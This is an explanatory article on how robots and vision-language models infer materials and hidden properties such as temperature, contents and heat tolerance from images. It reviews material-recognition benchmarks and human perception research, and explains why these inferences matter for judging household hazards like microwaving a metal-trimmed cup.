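# How robots infer materials and physical properties, and why judging hazards depends on it

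## What must a robot know about an object before it can judge a hazard?

Suppose a person asks a household robot to heat some milk in the microwave, and the only cup within reach is white, glossy and half turned away from the camera. The cup may be heatproof glass or plastic, or it may have a thin gold band under the rim. *Cooking with Microwave Ovens*, a US Department of Agriculture guide, lists heatproof glass as safe. It rules out margarine tubs and similar cold-storage plastic, because chemicals can migrate into the food, and china with metallic trim, because gold paint can cause sparks. Even a robot that always recognises a cup must infer the cup's material before it can tell whether to start the microwave.

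Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that recognising objects is not enough to judge hazards in a home. Near electronics, a robot should move a cup of water differently from an empty one, and when it touches one object, it may move another connected by a cord.

### Models, properties and hazards

Most work in this field uses two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes systems whose model only picks from a list of ready-made skills. The real-robot trial in *SENTINEL* (2025) falls outside this definition because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a plan, which the robot carried out using a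 library of fixed motions such as "pick up" and "close". The difference matters for hazards because an engineer can ask a VLM what a cup is made of and check the answer. A VLA outputs only movements, so the engineer can see what it has learned about the cup's material only through what the arm does.

A physical property is a lasting feature of an object, such as its material, mass, stiffness or flammability. An object's state, such as being hot, full, electrically live or open, can change while the object stays the same. *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents* (2023) includes a multiple-choice question in which two microwaves share the same properties, metal and very heavy, but differ in state, since one is clean and free to use and the other is broken. Usage varies, and *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) groups weight, material and "lidded or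 open" together under "properties". The distinction is useful because a state may change after the robot observes it. A robot that learns on Monday that a pan is steel can still rely on that on Tuesday, but it can't rely on Monday's temperature reading.

A hidden property is a property or state that the available camera images do not determine. In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) count a property as visible only if the pixels determine it without help from the object's identity or any other statistical proxy. Although one of their bottles was semi-transparent amber plastic or glass, no frame they inspected showed a difference between full and empty, so they moved it to the hidden group. Whether a property is hidden depends on the view as much as on the object. An opaque wall hides a liquid level that would be visible through a clear one, and a hand hides the surface texture it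 covers.

A hazard is an object or condition that can cause harm when combined with certain actions. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power strip below a potted plant. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is not, and watering is harmless if no power strip is there. The draft revision of the machinery-safety standard ISO 12100 (ISO, 2025) similarly defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO restricts harm to injury and damage to health. Tsai and colleagues also count damage to animals, property and the robot itself, which suits a home better.

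An annex to the ISO draft links hot objects to burns, live parts to electric shock, falling objects to crushing and fumes to poisoning. An ordinary camera is poor at detecting several of these hazards. Flinn Scientific, a supplier to school laboratories, warns that a hot plate looks the same hot or cold. Missouri Poison Center notes that torch fuel and pine cleaner look just like apple juice once someone has poured them into a drinks bottle. Most laboratory glassware tolerates only a certain range of temperatures, and the University of Vermont refers its staff to the manufacturer for that range.

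| Harm | A typical action | What it depends on | What an ordinary camera can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | Handing someone a pan | Temperature (state) | Flame, steam or a red glow; otherwise nothing |
| Fire | Setting a bottle beside a lit burner | Flammability of the contents (property) | The burner's flame and any label, but not the flammability |
| Shock | Wiping or cutting a cord | Whether the cord is live (state) | Damage and the position of the plug, but not the voltage |
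| Breakage | Pouring boiling water into a jar | Heat tolerance of the glass (property), cracks (state) | Large cracks, but not the tolerance |
| Poisoning | Pouring a drink | What the liquid is (property) | Colour and label, but not the composition |
| Crushing | Lifting a box above a person | Mass (property), fill level (state) | Size, and the fill level if the walls are clear |

### Separating knowledge from perception

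The chance that an action does harm, given what the robot has observed, splits into two parts:

P(harm | observation, action) = Σ P(harm | property, action) × P(property | observation)

The sum runs over every value the property might have, here the three possible cups. P(harm | property, action) comes from the robot's knowledge, for example how likely harm is if the cup is metal-trimmed and the oven runs. P(property | observation) comes from its perception, for example how likely it is, given the images, that the cup is metal-trimmed.

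The formula combines the law of total probability with two assumptions. The first is that, once the property is known, the images add no information about harm. The second is that choosing an action does not by itself change what the cup is made of. The first assumption often fails, but this is easy to fix. If the images also show a child reaching for the oven door, the robot has to sum over the child's position as well. "Property" in the formula therefore stands for everything about the scene that is relevant to the harm, including states and relations between objects.

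The numbers in this example are invented. The action is running the oven for one minute with milk in the cup, and harm means sparks, a cracked cup or contaminated milk.

| The cup is | Chance of harm if so | Robot's belief from the image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatproof glass | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Cold-storage plastic | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Metal-trimmed | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.083 |

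The robot should expect harm about 8 times in 100, even though it thinks the cup is probably fine. Plastic contributes more to this risk than metal does because it is the more likely of the two bad cases. So if the robot turns the cup and finds no gold band, most of the risk remains. Suppose turning the cup would reveal a band nine times in ten if there were one. When the robot sees none, its belief in metal falls from 5% to about 0.5%, but the total chance of harm falls only from 8.3% to about 5.9%. Looking for a microwave-safe label on the base would help more, because it would also give evidence about the plastic.

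Suppose the cup does have metal trim, so that the true chance of harm is 0.60, and two robots both misjudge it. The first misses the metal band and believes the cup is glass with probability 0.98, giving plastic and metal 0.01 each. Its estimate of harm is 0.0098 + 0.003 + 0.006, or about 2%. The second sees the band but believes metal trim does harm in only 2% of cases, so its estimate is also 2%. Both press start, and an observer couldn't tell from the sparks which mistake each robot had made. The first made a perceptual error, a wrong belief about what is in the scene or what it is like. The second made a knowledge error, a wrong belief about what a correctly perceived object or action can cause. A better camera would help only the first robot, and a safety manual would help only the second.

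Researchers can separate the errors by testing one part at a time. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a complete written description of a kitchen, including each object's material, temperature and cleanliness. The models don't have to perceive these properties, so their remaining mistakes concern consequences or planning. Each of the 41 hazards follows the structure of P(harm | property, action) by specifying an action, the kinds of object involved, and the property values that make the action dangerous. For instance, whether wiping a stove burner is hazardous depends on the burner's temperature and whether it is on. Zeng and colleagues test only the inference of properties. They ask which of two bottles contains more liquid and never whether anything is dangerous, so knowledge of hazards cannot affect the answers.

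A robot also needs to know more than which materials are dangerous. Metal is generally dangerous in a microwave, but the USDA permits small pieces of foil to shield a drumstick, provided the foil is new and smooth, covers no more than a quarter of the food and stays at least an inch from the oven walls. A robot that knew only that the foil was metal would refuse this harmless request. To do better, it would also have to perceive how smooth the foil is and how far it is from the walls.

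Under the formula, a robot needs to know the properties and states that change the chance of harm from the action it is about to take. It can ignore the rest until the action changes. If the order were to carry the empty cup to the table, the chance of harm would be about the same whether or not the glass cup had a gold band, so the robot's belief about the band would drop out of the sum.

A robot must also know how objects relate to one another. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot checks only the clearance between its arm and the pitcher, it can drag the pitcher off the table without touching it. The error is one of perception if the robot missed the cord's path, but if it detected the path and pulled anyway, it failed either to predict the effect or to act on the prediction.

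*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) has a blunt rule for when the robot has no idea what an object is made of: a running microwave with such an object inside is dangerous in itself. In the sum, this amounts to adding "unknown" as a fourth kind of cup and setting its chance of harm to 1. That is a defensible default for a microwave, but a robot that applied it to every property of every object would do very little. How to weigh caution against usefulness is a separate problem.

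### Three routes to a property

A robot can arrive at P(property | observation) by direct visual evidence, by inference from the kind of object, or by measurement.

Direct visual evidence covers what Zeng and colleagues count as visible, such as a gold band in the image or milk halfway up a clear bottle. The evidence can also come from an earlier frame. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on a two-step job in which the user first asks the robot to move a pan that was being heated onto a wooden board, then asks it to hand them the pan. In the second step the pan may not look hot, so the robot has to remember that it saw the pan being heated. A robot can also read a printed label through its camera, but it must still trust that the label matches the contents.

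When an image doesn't show a property, a robot can infer it from the kind of object. If the robot recognises a kettle, it can infer that the kettle may be hot, because kettles often are. It assumes that this kettle is as likely to be hot as kettles in general. Much of everyday competence depends on this kind of inference. Without it, a robot might grasp a hot kettle by the body instead of the handle.

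Judging a hazard by recognizing the type of object fails when the object is unusual. The National Capital Poison Center in the United States describes a 14-year-old boy who drank from an energy drink bottle and then discovered that it held windshield washer fluid containing methanol, a very poisonous alcohol. Looking at the bottle more closely would not reveal the danger, because somebody had refilled it without leaving a mark on the outside. If one energy drink bottle in a thousand held poison, a robot that identified such bottles perfectly would put the chance of poison at 0.1% for every one of them, including the bottle with methanol in it. The robot's confidence may be well calibrated, meaning that across all bottles it is right as often as it expects to be. Better recognition would make its estimate for the methanol bottle slightly worse, by removing any remaining doubt that it is an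 energy drink bottle.

People also infer an object's properties from its kind and get them wrong, as the boy did. National Capital Poison Center's *Look-alike liquids* describes a man who reaches for a fruit drink to wash down a pain pill and swallows household cleaner. The boy's case suggests a distinction that a robot's designer could use: this inference is fairly safe as a reason to suspect a hazard, but much weaker as a reason to rule one out. A robot that suspects a kettle is hot because kettles often are loses only the time for a quick check if it is wrong. But the assumption that drinks bottles hold drinks is wrong in just those cases where someone gets hurt.

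Training can unintentionally strengthen this sort of guessing. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on video alone, its accuracy on hidden properties rose from chance to 67%. They suspect it had learned to rely on visual correlates, for example guessing how many elastic bands were in a stretched bundle from the bundle's thickness. Thickness does carry information about the number of bands, but the method fails when the bands themselves are thicker.

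Measurement determines the property of the individual object, whatever its kind. It may use a sensor other than an ordinary camera, or it may use interactive perception, which means acting on an object, for example by lifting or tapping it, to learn about it. Electricians rely on measurement to check whether wires are live. eLCOSH's *Electrical Safety*, a student manual for the electrical trades, tells workers to test a circuit before they begin, even though they have switched it off. Sensors differ in how close they must be to what they measure. The four-legged robot in *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) has two thermal sensors that detect heat from a distance and together cover 87 degrees of the view ahead, but its gamma-ray detector measures radiation only at the detector's own location.

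The robot can test the cup for metal without special equipment. USDA suggests placing the cup in the microwave near, but not touching, a glass measure holding a cup of water, and running the microwave on high for one minute. If the cup being tested comes out warm or hot, there is metal in the material or the glaze. This test detects metal that no camera could see. It doesn't show whether a plastic tub leaches chemicals into milk, so it covers only one of the two dangerous cups in the example. The test also carries its own risk, which depends on the kind of cup, because the robot has to run the microwave with the suspect cup inside to find out whether doing so is safe. Running it for a minute with a cup of water alongside is much less risky than heating the milk, but a cup with a visible gold band should not go in at all.

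## How accurately do vision-language models recognise materials from images?

If a robot could identify the cup's material from a photograph, it would not have to test the cup in the microwave. In one difficult test, GPT-4V, a VLM from 2023, named the right material for only 43% of image regions covering 21 materials. It reached 74% on cleaner photographs of the same materials. Newer models do better on related questions, but few of those questions are about materials. A model could also score highly on some of the tests by recognising the object and ignoring its surface.

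### From pixels to the word "ceramic"

CLIP (2021), which matches pictures with text, is the simplest case. It learned from pairs of images and captions to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called vectors. Lin, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *FMMC*, used a version trained on about two billion pairs. They turned each material word into a vector t, turned the test image into a vector v, and took the word whose vector lay nearest:

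answer = the material k for which similarity(v, tₖ) is highest

CLIP must choose from the list it is given. With 21 materials, a random guess would be right 4.8% of the time.

A VLM such as GPT-4V writes its answer instead. In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, and a connector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model uses these and the question to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. If "ceramic" is the most likely, the model writes it. No separate step measures gloss, grain or translucency. The vectors carry information about both the surface and what the object is, and either can make "ceramic" the most likely word.

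The two kinds of evidence appear together in this sum over the kinds of object that the picture might show:

P(ceramic | image) = Σ P(ceramic | kind, surface) × P(kind | image)

A model answers from object identity when the surface doesn't affect its estimate of the material, so that P(ceramic | kind, surface) equals P(ceramic | kind). For example, it recognises a mug and answers "ceramic" because most mugs are ceramic. Training does little to discourage this, because the model gets the same reward for the right word whichever evidence it used, and captions name objects far more often than they describe surfaces.

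An ordinary accuracy score can hide a model's habit of guessing the material from the type of object. Suppose a test contains 100 mugs, 90 ceramic and 10 enamelled steel. A model that calls every mug ceramic scores 90%. A model that examines the surface and is right 85% of the time on both materials scores 85%. The second model is better for a robot about to use a microwave, because it identifies eight or nine of the steel mugs and the first model identifies none.

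### From labelled surfaces to general-purpose models

Early work relied on datasets in which people had labelled surfaces. According to Lin and colleagues, OpenSurfaces (2013) has 19,000 indoor images and 37 materials, MINC (2015) has about 400,000 images and 23 materials, and DMS (2022) has 44,560 images with 3.2 million labelled segments and 52 materials. Labelling segments suits objects made of several materials, such as a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle.

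The PhysObjects dataset, released in 2023, covers whole household objects rather than surfaces. Its creators collected people's judgements of the objects' physical properties and used them to fine-tune an existing VLM, InstructBLIP, into PG-InstructBLIP. These labels record what people conclude from a picture, so a model trained on them can learn to guess as people do, but it also learns their mistakes where appearance misleads them.

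Since then, researchers have mostly tested off-the-shelf general-purpose models, and on much more than materials. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers properties such as mass and elasticity, as well as spatial relations, scenes and physical events. Gundawar and colleagues test whether a model has the knowledge a robot needs before it handles an object. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PercepTax benchmark, in which a model usually has to pick out the object with a given property. Lin and colleagues returned to naming materials. Most recently, *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested whether models judge a material consistently when the lighting or the object's shape changes.

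| Source | Test | Chance level | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | 10,002 four-option questions on images and video | 25% | GPT-4o 49%, people 96% |
| Gundawar and colleagues | 12 properties of objects in 679 web photographs and 67 robot scenes | 25–50%, depending on the property | Llama 4 Maverick 49%, averaged over six properties |
| Lee and colleagues | 28,033 questions on 5,802 images, using 84 attributes | Not stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro 78% on photographs, 56% on synthetic images |
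| Lin and colleagues | Naming the material in 1,050 images from DMS, 21 materials | 4.8% for CLIP, undefined for GPT-4V's free answers | CLIP 38%, GPT-4V 43% |

The newest models in the table are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Lee and colleagues tested. All three date from 2025 and have successors. The scores below are therefore a poor guide to what a robot built on a 2026 frontier model could recognise, though weaknesses in the tests' design would affect a new model's score too.

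### Naming the material

Lin and colleagues built their main test from 50 DMS images for each of 21 materials. They also collected 630 photographs from Google Images, 30 for each material. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model named the material correctly, for wood and the materials that matter most to the microwave example.

| Material | CLIP, DMS | GPT-4V, DMS | CLIP, Google | GPT-4V, Google |
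|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 52 | 24 | 83 | 76 |
| Ceramic | 2 | 30 | 56 | 66 |
| Plastic | 24 | 36 | 40 | 96 |
| Metal | 32 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
| Wood | 36 | 80 | 76 | 90 |
| All 21 materials | 38 | 43 | 81 | 74 |

With 50 images per material, each DMS figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between rows mean little. The differences between the two sets of photographs are much too large to be chance. Accuracy on the DMS photographs is 43 points lower for CLIP and 31 points lower for GPT-4V, although both sets show the same 21 materials.

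Lin and colleagues describe their Google photographs as higher in quality, and they show that images of a single material vary more in DMS than in FMD, an older and easier set of ten materials. Object identity may also explain part of the drop, because a region of a room, such as a stretch of wall or the side of a cupboard, offers fewer clues to what the object is than a photograph of a vase does. This is a guess, since nobody varied the clues separately. A household robot sees cluttered rooms, so the DMS scores are probably closer to what it would achieve.

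GPT-4V's score is also lower than it should be because of how Lin and colleagues marked it. They asked it to identify the material of the unmasked area and counted the reply as correct only if it contained the exact class label. On FMD, GPT-4V got 19% for foliage, where CLIP got 93%. On the Google photographs, it got 16% for gemstone, where CLIP got 100%. It is hard to believe that GPT-4V can't recognise leaves, so it probably wrote "leaf" or "amethyst" and received no credit. CLIP chose its answers from a list of labels, so it could not lose marks for wording.

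Another experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this reading. They had GPT-4V describe each surface in words, converted the description into a vector with CLIP, and trained a small classifier to assign one of the 21 labels from that vector. This method scored 64% on the DMS images, against 43% for GPT-4V's direct answers, so the descriptions evidently contained much information about the material that the direct answers, as marked, did not. Adding vectors from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, left the DMS score at 64%. Even this combined system identified only 20% of the ceramic and 40% of the glass correctly, so marking accounts for only part of the difficulty.

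The test leaves out some small but dangerous parts because Lin and colleagues kept only connected regions of more than 10,000 pixels. A gold band five pixels deep on a cup a thousand pixels wide covers only about 5,000 pixels. A model could label every such cup "ceramic" and get a perfect score without detecting the metal that causes sparks in a microwave.

GPT-4V's 58% is also only the share of metal regions that it called metal. A robot that receives the answer "ceramic" needs to know how often things given that answer are really metal, which depends on how common metal is. As a simplified example, if GPT-4V called every metal cup it missed "ceramic" and never misnamed a ceramic one, then in a test with equal numbers of each, 42 of every 142 cups called ceramic would be metal, or 30%. In a cupboard with one metal cup for every nine ceramic ones, the figure would be 4.5%. Lin and colleagues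 balanced their classes so that common materials could not dominate the average. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores must be adjusted for how common each material is in the robot's surroundings before the robot can use them.

The same researchers trained an image classifier on more than 20,000 synthetic images generated with Stable Diffusion. ChatGPT proposed combinations of object and material for the images, and people removed the implausible ones. The classifier scored 89% on the Google photographs, compared with 71% for one trained on DMS, but it did worse on the DMS test, with 60% against 67%. Filtering for plausibility gives cleaner labels, but it also biases a model against unusual objects. People removed metal sponges, for example, although steel-wool scourers more or less fit that description and a kitchen robot should be able to recognise them.

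### Picking out an object by its properties

PercepTax marks several objects in a picture with coloured boxes and asks, for instance, which of them is made of metal. Its questions come in three main levels of difficulty, apart from those about position. Object description asks which object fits a short description. Attribute matching asks about one property. What Lee and colleagues call taxonomy reasoning requires the model to work out which properties matter, as in "Which object would be most affected by high heat?" These are the percentages correct on real photographs:

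| Model (2025) | Object description | Attribute matching | Taxonomy reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 81 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 78 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 52 | 40 |

The 81% for attribute matching is weak evidence of how well models recognise materials, because only 232 of the 2,333 attribute questions on real photographs ask about material. Another 19 ask about other physical properties, and the rest ask what an object is for or what someone can do with it. A model that recognises a chair can answer that people sit on it without examining the chair's surface.

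Taxonomy reasoning includes a separate score for materials, based on 585 questions about real photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 53% of these correctly and GPT-5 answered 51%, the lowest score for each model across the three categories. Lee and colleagues then gave each model a worked example of reasoning from objects to their properties. GPT-5's score rose by 8 points on questions about function but by only about 1 point on questions about materials, and Gemini's scores showed the same pattern. The example may have helped the models organise information they already had, without giving them better evidence of what things were made of.

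Even the questions about materials may not require a model to examine a surface, because of how Lee and colleagues made the labels. They had Gemini describe each kind of object, including its material, then grouped the descriptions into clusters and had people correct the groups. In their published examples, a table is wood, and a basin and an ashtray are ceramic. A model that had learned only these associations would answer correctly whenever the object in the picture was typical. Annotators also removed 31.7% of the finished questions, either because the label did not match the image or because of other faults. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also means that a steel table labelled as wood would be removed from the test instead of staying in as a hard question.

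In a published example from Lee and colleagues, a model is asked which object is made of slate and should choose the chalkboard. They say appearance alone can't settle the question, and they are right, but a model can answer it by knowing that chalkboards are traditionally slate. Many modern ones are enamelled steel, so a test of surface perception would need two chalkboards, one slate and one steel.

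Models score lower on synthetic images, which are rendered in a game engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 92% to 60% on object description, which suggests that much of its trouble with these images is in recognising the objects. Rendering does not explain the whole drop, because the synthetic part also uses fewer kinds of object, 204 against 892. Since 4,130 of the 4,715 reasoning questions about materials use synthetic images, an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect performance on those images.

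Chow and colleagues went further in trying to prevent models from answering from general knowledge. Reviewers checked that no question could be answered from common sense without the images, and the researchers included objects that look alike at first but behave differently later. Most of the properties they test, such as friction, density and elasticity, can be seen in how objects move, so many questions come with video.

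GPT-4o (2024) got 57% of the questions on object properties, where people got 97%. Because a quarter of all guesses are right, it helps to correct for chance:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 43% for GPT-4o and 96% for people. It also lowers GPT-4o's score on scene understanding, which includes temperature, light and camera position, from 30% to 7%, so the model did hardly better than guessing.

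Chow and colleagues found that three open models did about as well with a single frame as with several. A model that gains nothing from seeing a ball bounce is probably judging its elasticity from its appearance. Larger models were not reliably better, and the extra training data for some newer ones consisted mainly of image descriptions. Data about physical properties did help. Fine-tuning on part of PhysBench raised the success rate of a simulated robot arm guided by GPT-4o from 20% to 60% on a task that required judging force.

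### Scores worse than guessing

Gundawar and colleagues test models on properties, affordances and constraints. An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as sitting on a chair, and a constraint is a condition that prevents an action. In the property questions, the model sees an object in a box and must choose one of a few listed answers. The paper uses material as an example of a property but doesn't score it. The 12 properties it does score include hardness, contents, sealing and density, which are related closely enough to material to matter for hazards.

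Some of the scores can't be measurements of perception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) got 0.0% for weight on the web photographs, where random guessing among the four options would have been right for about 170 of the 679 images. The same model got 51% on the photographs from a humanoid robot. GPT-4.1 (2025) got 4% on the web photographs and 43% on the robot's. Most likely, these models worded their answers in a way that the scoring did not accept, perhaps by writing "bulky" where the label was "heavy".

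Some of the labels also overlap, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The options for colour are monochromatic, multicoloured, metallic and matte, but a plain steel pan is both monochromatic and metallic. Llama 4 Maverick (2025) had the best colour score on the web photographs, at 36%, which surely understates its ability to see colour. The options for hardness are hard, soft and brittle, but a china mug is both hard and brittle. Llama 4 Maverick scored 15% on hardness, less than half of what guessing would give.

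A model's score can look better than it is when most objects have the same label. In the web photographs, 93% of objects are labelled "non-consumable", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) scored 91% on this property, slightly less than it would have scored by always giving that answer. Llama 4 Maverick's 90% on whether an object is sealed is more impressive, because always answering "unsealed" would score only 57%. But on the robot's photographs its score fell to 40%, while always answering "sealed" would have scored 60%. A robot deciding whether it can tip a bottle should therefore not rely on the web score.

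Affordances were harder to identify. Llama 4 Scout (2025) did best, naming at least one expected use for 41% of objects on average. When Gundawar and colleagues required every expected use, nearly all scores dropped to zero. Their lists contain at most three uses, initially chosen by one annotator per kind of object, so a model could name sensible uses and still fail.

On constraints, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had the best average, 26%. It scored 90% on ten simulated scenes about a blocked object, but only 30% when the camera showed the same ten scenes from another angle. The correct answer to all 53 questions with the real robot is "no", with a reason. One question, for example, is whether a pen can go into a penstand that turns out to be upside down. These questions can show that a model overlooks obstacles, but not that it sees obstacles where there are none and would refuse to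 put a pen in an upright penstand.

### Hazards that the benchmarks leave out

These benchmarks hardly cover flammability. The closest term in PAC Bench is "burnable", which Gundawar and colleagues list with "edible" and "disposable" as a synonym for "consumable". Under that scheme, a wooden chair is non-consumable because it is reusable, even though it burns. Lee and colleagues ask which object heat would damage most, and in one of their examples the answer is snow goggles. An object can warp in the heat without catching fire, so a correct answer wouldn't show what a robot should keep away from a burner.

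Temperature gets little more attention. Chow and colleagues include it in their scene understanding score, which also covers lighting and viewpoint. PercepTax asks which object would feel coldest to the touch in a cold room. This is a question about materials, since objects left in the same room reach about the same temperature and metal feels colder only because it draws heat from the hand faster. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise when a pan is hot.

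None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can tell if a cord or an appliance is live. Lee and colleagues give "conductive" as an example of a property that colour and shape do not reveal, but it is not one of the 17 physical properties they ask about. In any case, a cord can be conductive without being live.

How these tests are made helps explain the omissions. Lee and colleagues keep a question only if it has exactly one correct answer, and you usually can't tell from a photograph whether a cord is live. Contents can also be hard to judge. When the annotators who labelled the web photographs for PAC Bench were asked whether the object had anything in it, they answered "don't know" for 130 of the 679 images. The models had to choose between "contains" and "empty", with no "don't know" option.

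## How do people recognise materials, and how do models compare?

People are good at recognising materials from photographs, picking the right one of ten about 85% of the time, though some of a model's mistakes may be ones that anybody would make from the same picture. In a November 2026 test, the best open-weight VLM (one whose parameters anyone can download) came within a few points of people when the task was only to match surfaces.

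### Why one image fits many materials

In *On seeing stuff*, Adelson (2001) pointed to fields that had long taken the look of materials seriously, such as painting, computer graphics and mineralogy. In a talk with the same title, Adelson (2002) imagined a domestic robot that finds something white on a countertop. It could be sugar, a napkin or cream cheese, and the robot would have to handle each differently.

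The difficulty starts with how an image forms. In simplified form, for one point on an object:

brightness = Σ light(i) × reflectance(i, camera) × cos(angle(i))

The sum runs over every direction i from which light arrives. Reflectance is the fraction of that light that the surface reflects to the camera, and it is the only term that depends on the material. The cosine accounts for light spreading more thinly when it strikes a surface at a slant, so it depends on the object's shape. The camera records only the total, not the individual terms.

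Many combinations of reflectance and lighting send the same amount of light to a camera. A white napkin that reflects 80% of the light, in a dim corner that receives 100 units, sends 80 units to the camera. A grey cloth that reflects 20%, under a lamp that supplies 400 units, also sends 80.

A robot that measured reflectance perfectly could still get the material wrong. *Recognizing Materials Using Perceptually Inspired Features* (Sharan, Liu and colleagues, 2013) shows that plastic, glass and wax can all be translucent, and that fabric, plastic and paper can have the same checkerboard pattern. Recognising a material therefore takes two inferences, from the image to the surface's optical properties and from those properties to the material.

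### Physics, shortcuts and experience

According to one account, inverse optics, the visual system uses the image to build an internal model of the scene's shape and lighting, and from that infers the reflectance of its surfaces. This requires extra assumptions, because the image alone doesn't determine the answer. Fleming, Dror and Adelson (2003), in *Real-world Illumination and the Perception of Surface Reflectance Properties*, proposed that people know roughly what real lighting is like and reject interpretations that would require strange lighting. Their participants matched surfaces more accurately under realistic lighting than under artificial patterns of light.

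On a rival account, real scenes are too complicated for this calculation, and people rely on simple measurements of the image instead. A glossy surface, for example, often has a few very bright pixels among many darker ones, and the shape of this brightness distribution correlates with how glossy people say the surface is. Measuring it takes little computation, but white specks painted on a matte cup could produce the same distribution.

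The psychologist Roland Fleming, in reviews published in 2014 and 2017, favoured a third account. He argued that people learn how appearances typically vary and place a new surface within that range, without estimating any physical quantity. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested this idea by training neural networks on rendered images of surfaces, without labels showing which were glossy. By learning to compress and predict the images, the networks came to separate gloss from lighting. They also made many of the same mistakes as people.

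The most direct test of inverse optics so far found evidence against it, at least for gloss. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) rendered thousands of objects and asked people to rate how glossy each one looked. The ratings agreed with one another but differed systematically from the true reflectance. The researchers then trained some networks to estimate the true reflectance and others to reproduce the human ratings. Only the first task needed deep networks, and a network with a single filter predicted the human ratings better than the best of the physically accurate networks. A model trained on people's labels, as PG-InstructBLIP was, may pick up similar errors.

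Gloss is only one property of a material, and simple measurements probably don't explain how people tell soap from stone. Liao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Material recognition from cross-category morphing*, used an image generator to blend soaps into rocks and rocks into squishy toys. They asked 27 people to choose among ten material categories and to rate each image for properties such as gloss and rigidity. The chosen category correlated strongly with perceived rigidity (0.67) and hardly at all with perceived gloss (0.11). A network that had learned only which images look alike did not organise the materials as people did. People seem to categorise materials partly by judging what they would be like to handle.

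Participants also made mistakes. For a typical image of unblended soap, 61% chose soap and 17% chose wax. Because a generator produced the images, a mistake here means only that a participant's answer differed from the category of the photographs the generator was trained on.

### Naming materials, quickly and from scraps

The standard measurement of human accuracy comes from the Flickr Material Database (FMD), which Lin and colleagues also used. It has 100 photographs for each of ten materials: fabric, foliage, glass, leather, metal, paper, plastic, stone, water and wood. Half are close-ups and half show whole objects. Sharan and colleagues had 2,500 online workers sort the photographs into the ten categories, with no time limit. Each worker saw 20 images in one of five versions. Some versions removed information about the surface, and others removed information about the object.

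| What workers saw | Correct (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.9% |
| Surface detail blurred, strong edges kept | 65.3% |
| Fine detail only, without colour | 64.8% |
| Surface scrambled in patches of 30 × 30 pixels | 46.9% |
| Surface scrambled in patches of 15 × 15 pixels | 38.7% |

The blurred images show that people, too, infer materials from objects. With the colour and most of the highlights gone, workers could still recognise an object such as a wine glass, and they identified the material correctly about two times in three. The scrambled images removed the object and kept the surface, and accuracy fell much further. It stayed well above chance, so the surface alone carries some information, though more for natural materials such as stone than for manufactured ones such as plastic. Surfaces are therefore less informative for a kitchen robot, which handles mostly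 manufactured materials.

Sharan and colleagues also built a system that recognised materials from measurements of colour, texture, reflectance and local shape. It was 57% accurate on the original photographs, far below people, but about as accurate as people on the scrambled ones. The human advantage at that time therefore came from using the whole object.

The 84.9% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4V's 43% in the last section, because the workers chose from a list and GPT-4V did not. FMD also covers only ten materials, while *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) narrowed 8,671 English nouns to 200 materials that a photograph can show. FMD has no category for ceramic, so it doesn't measure how well people recognise the material of a china cup.

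Sharan (2009), in *The perception of material qualities in real-world images*, found that observers could reliably sort materials in briefly flashed images. In glimpses of 40 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move to a second spot, they judged with surprising accuracy whether surfaces were matte or glossy, soft or rough, and whether flowers, fruit and desserts were real or fake.

### What the hands add

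When people can't learn enough about an object by looking, they touch it. Susan Lederman and Roberta Klatzky, psychologists who study touch, reported in *Hand Movements* (1987) that people choose their hand movements according to the property they want to judge. Blindfolded participants had to pick the object that best matched a sample on one property, such as hardness, and they tended to use the same movement each time they judged that property. Lederman and Klatzky called these movements exploratory procedures. The last column below adds what could go wrong if the object is a hazard.

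| Movement | Property it reveals | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbing sideways | Texture | A cut from a chipped edge |
| Pressing | Hardness | Cracking thin glass |
| Resting the hand still | Temperature | A burn |
| Lifting and holding | Weight | Spilling the contents |
| Wrapping the hand around it | Volume and rough shape | A burn over the whole palm |
| Following the edges | Exact shape | A cut |

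People learn something from each of these movements that a photograph may not show. Resting a hand on a cup also gives a clue to its material, since metal feels cold. Robots can copy most of these movements, but they need suitable sensors to learn anything from them.

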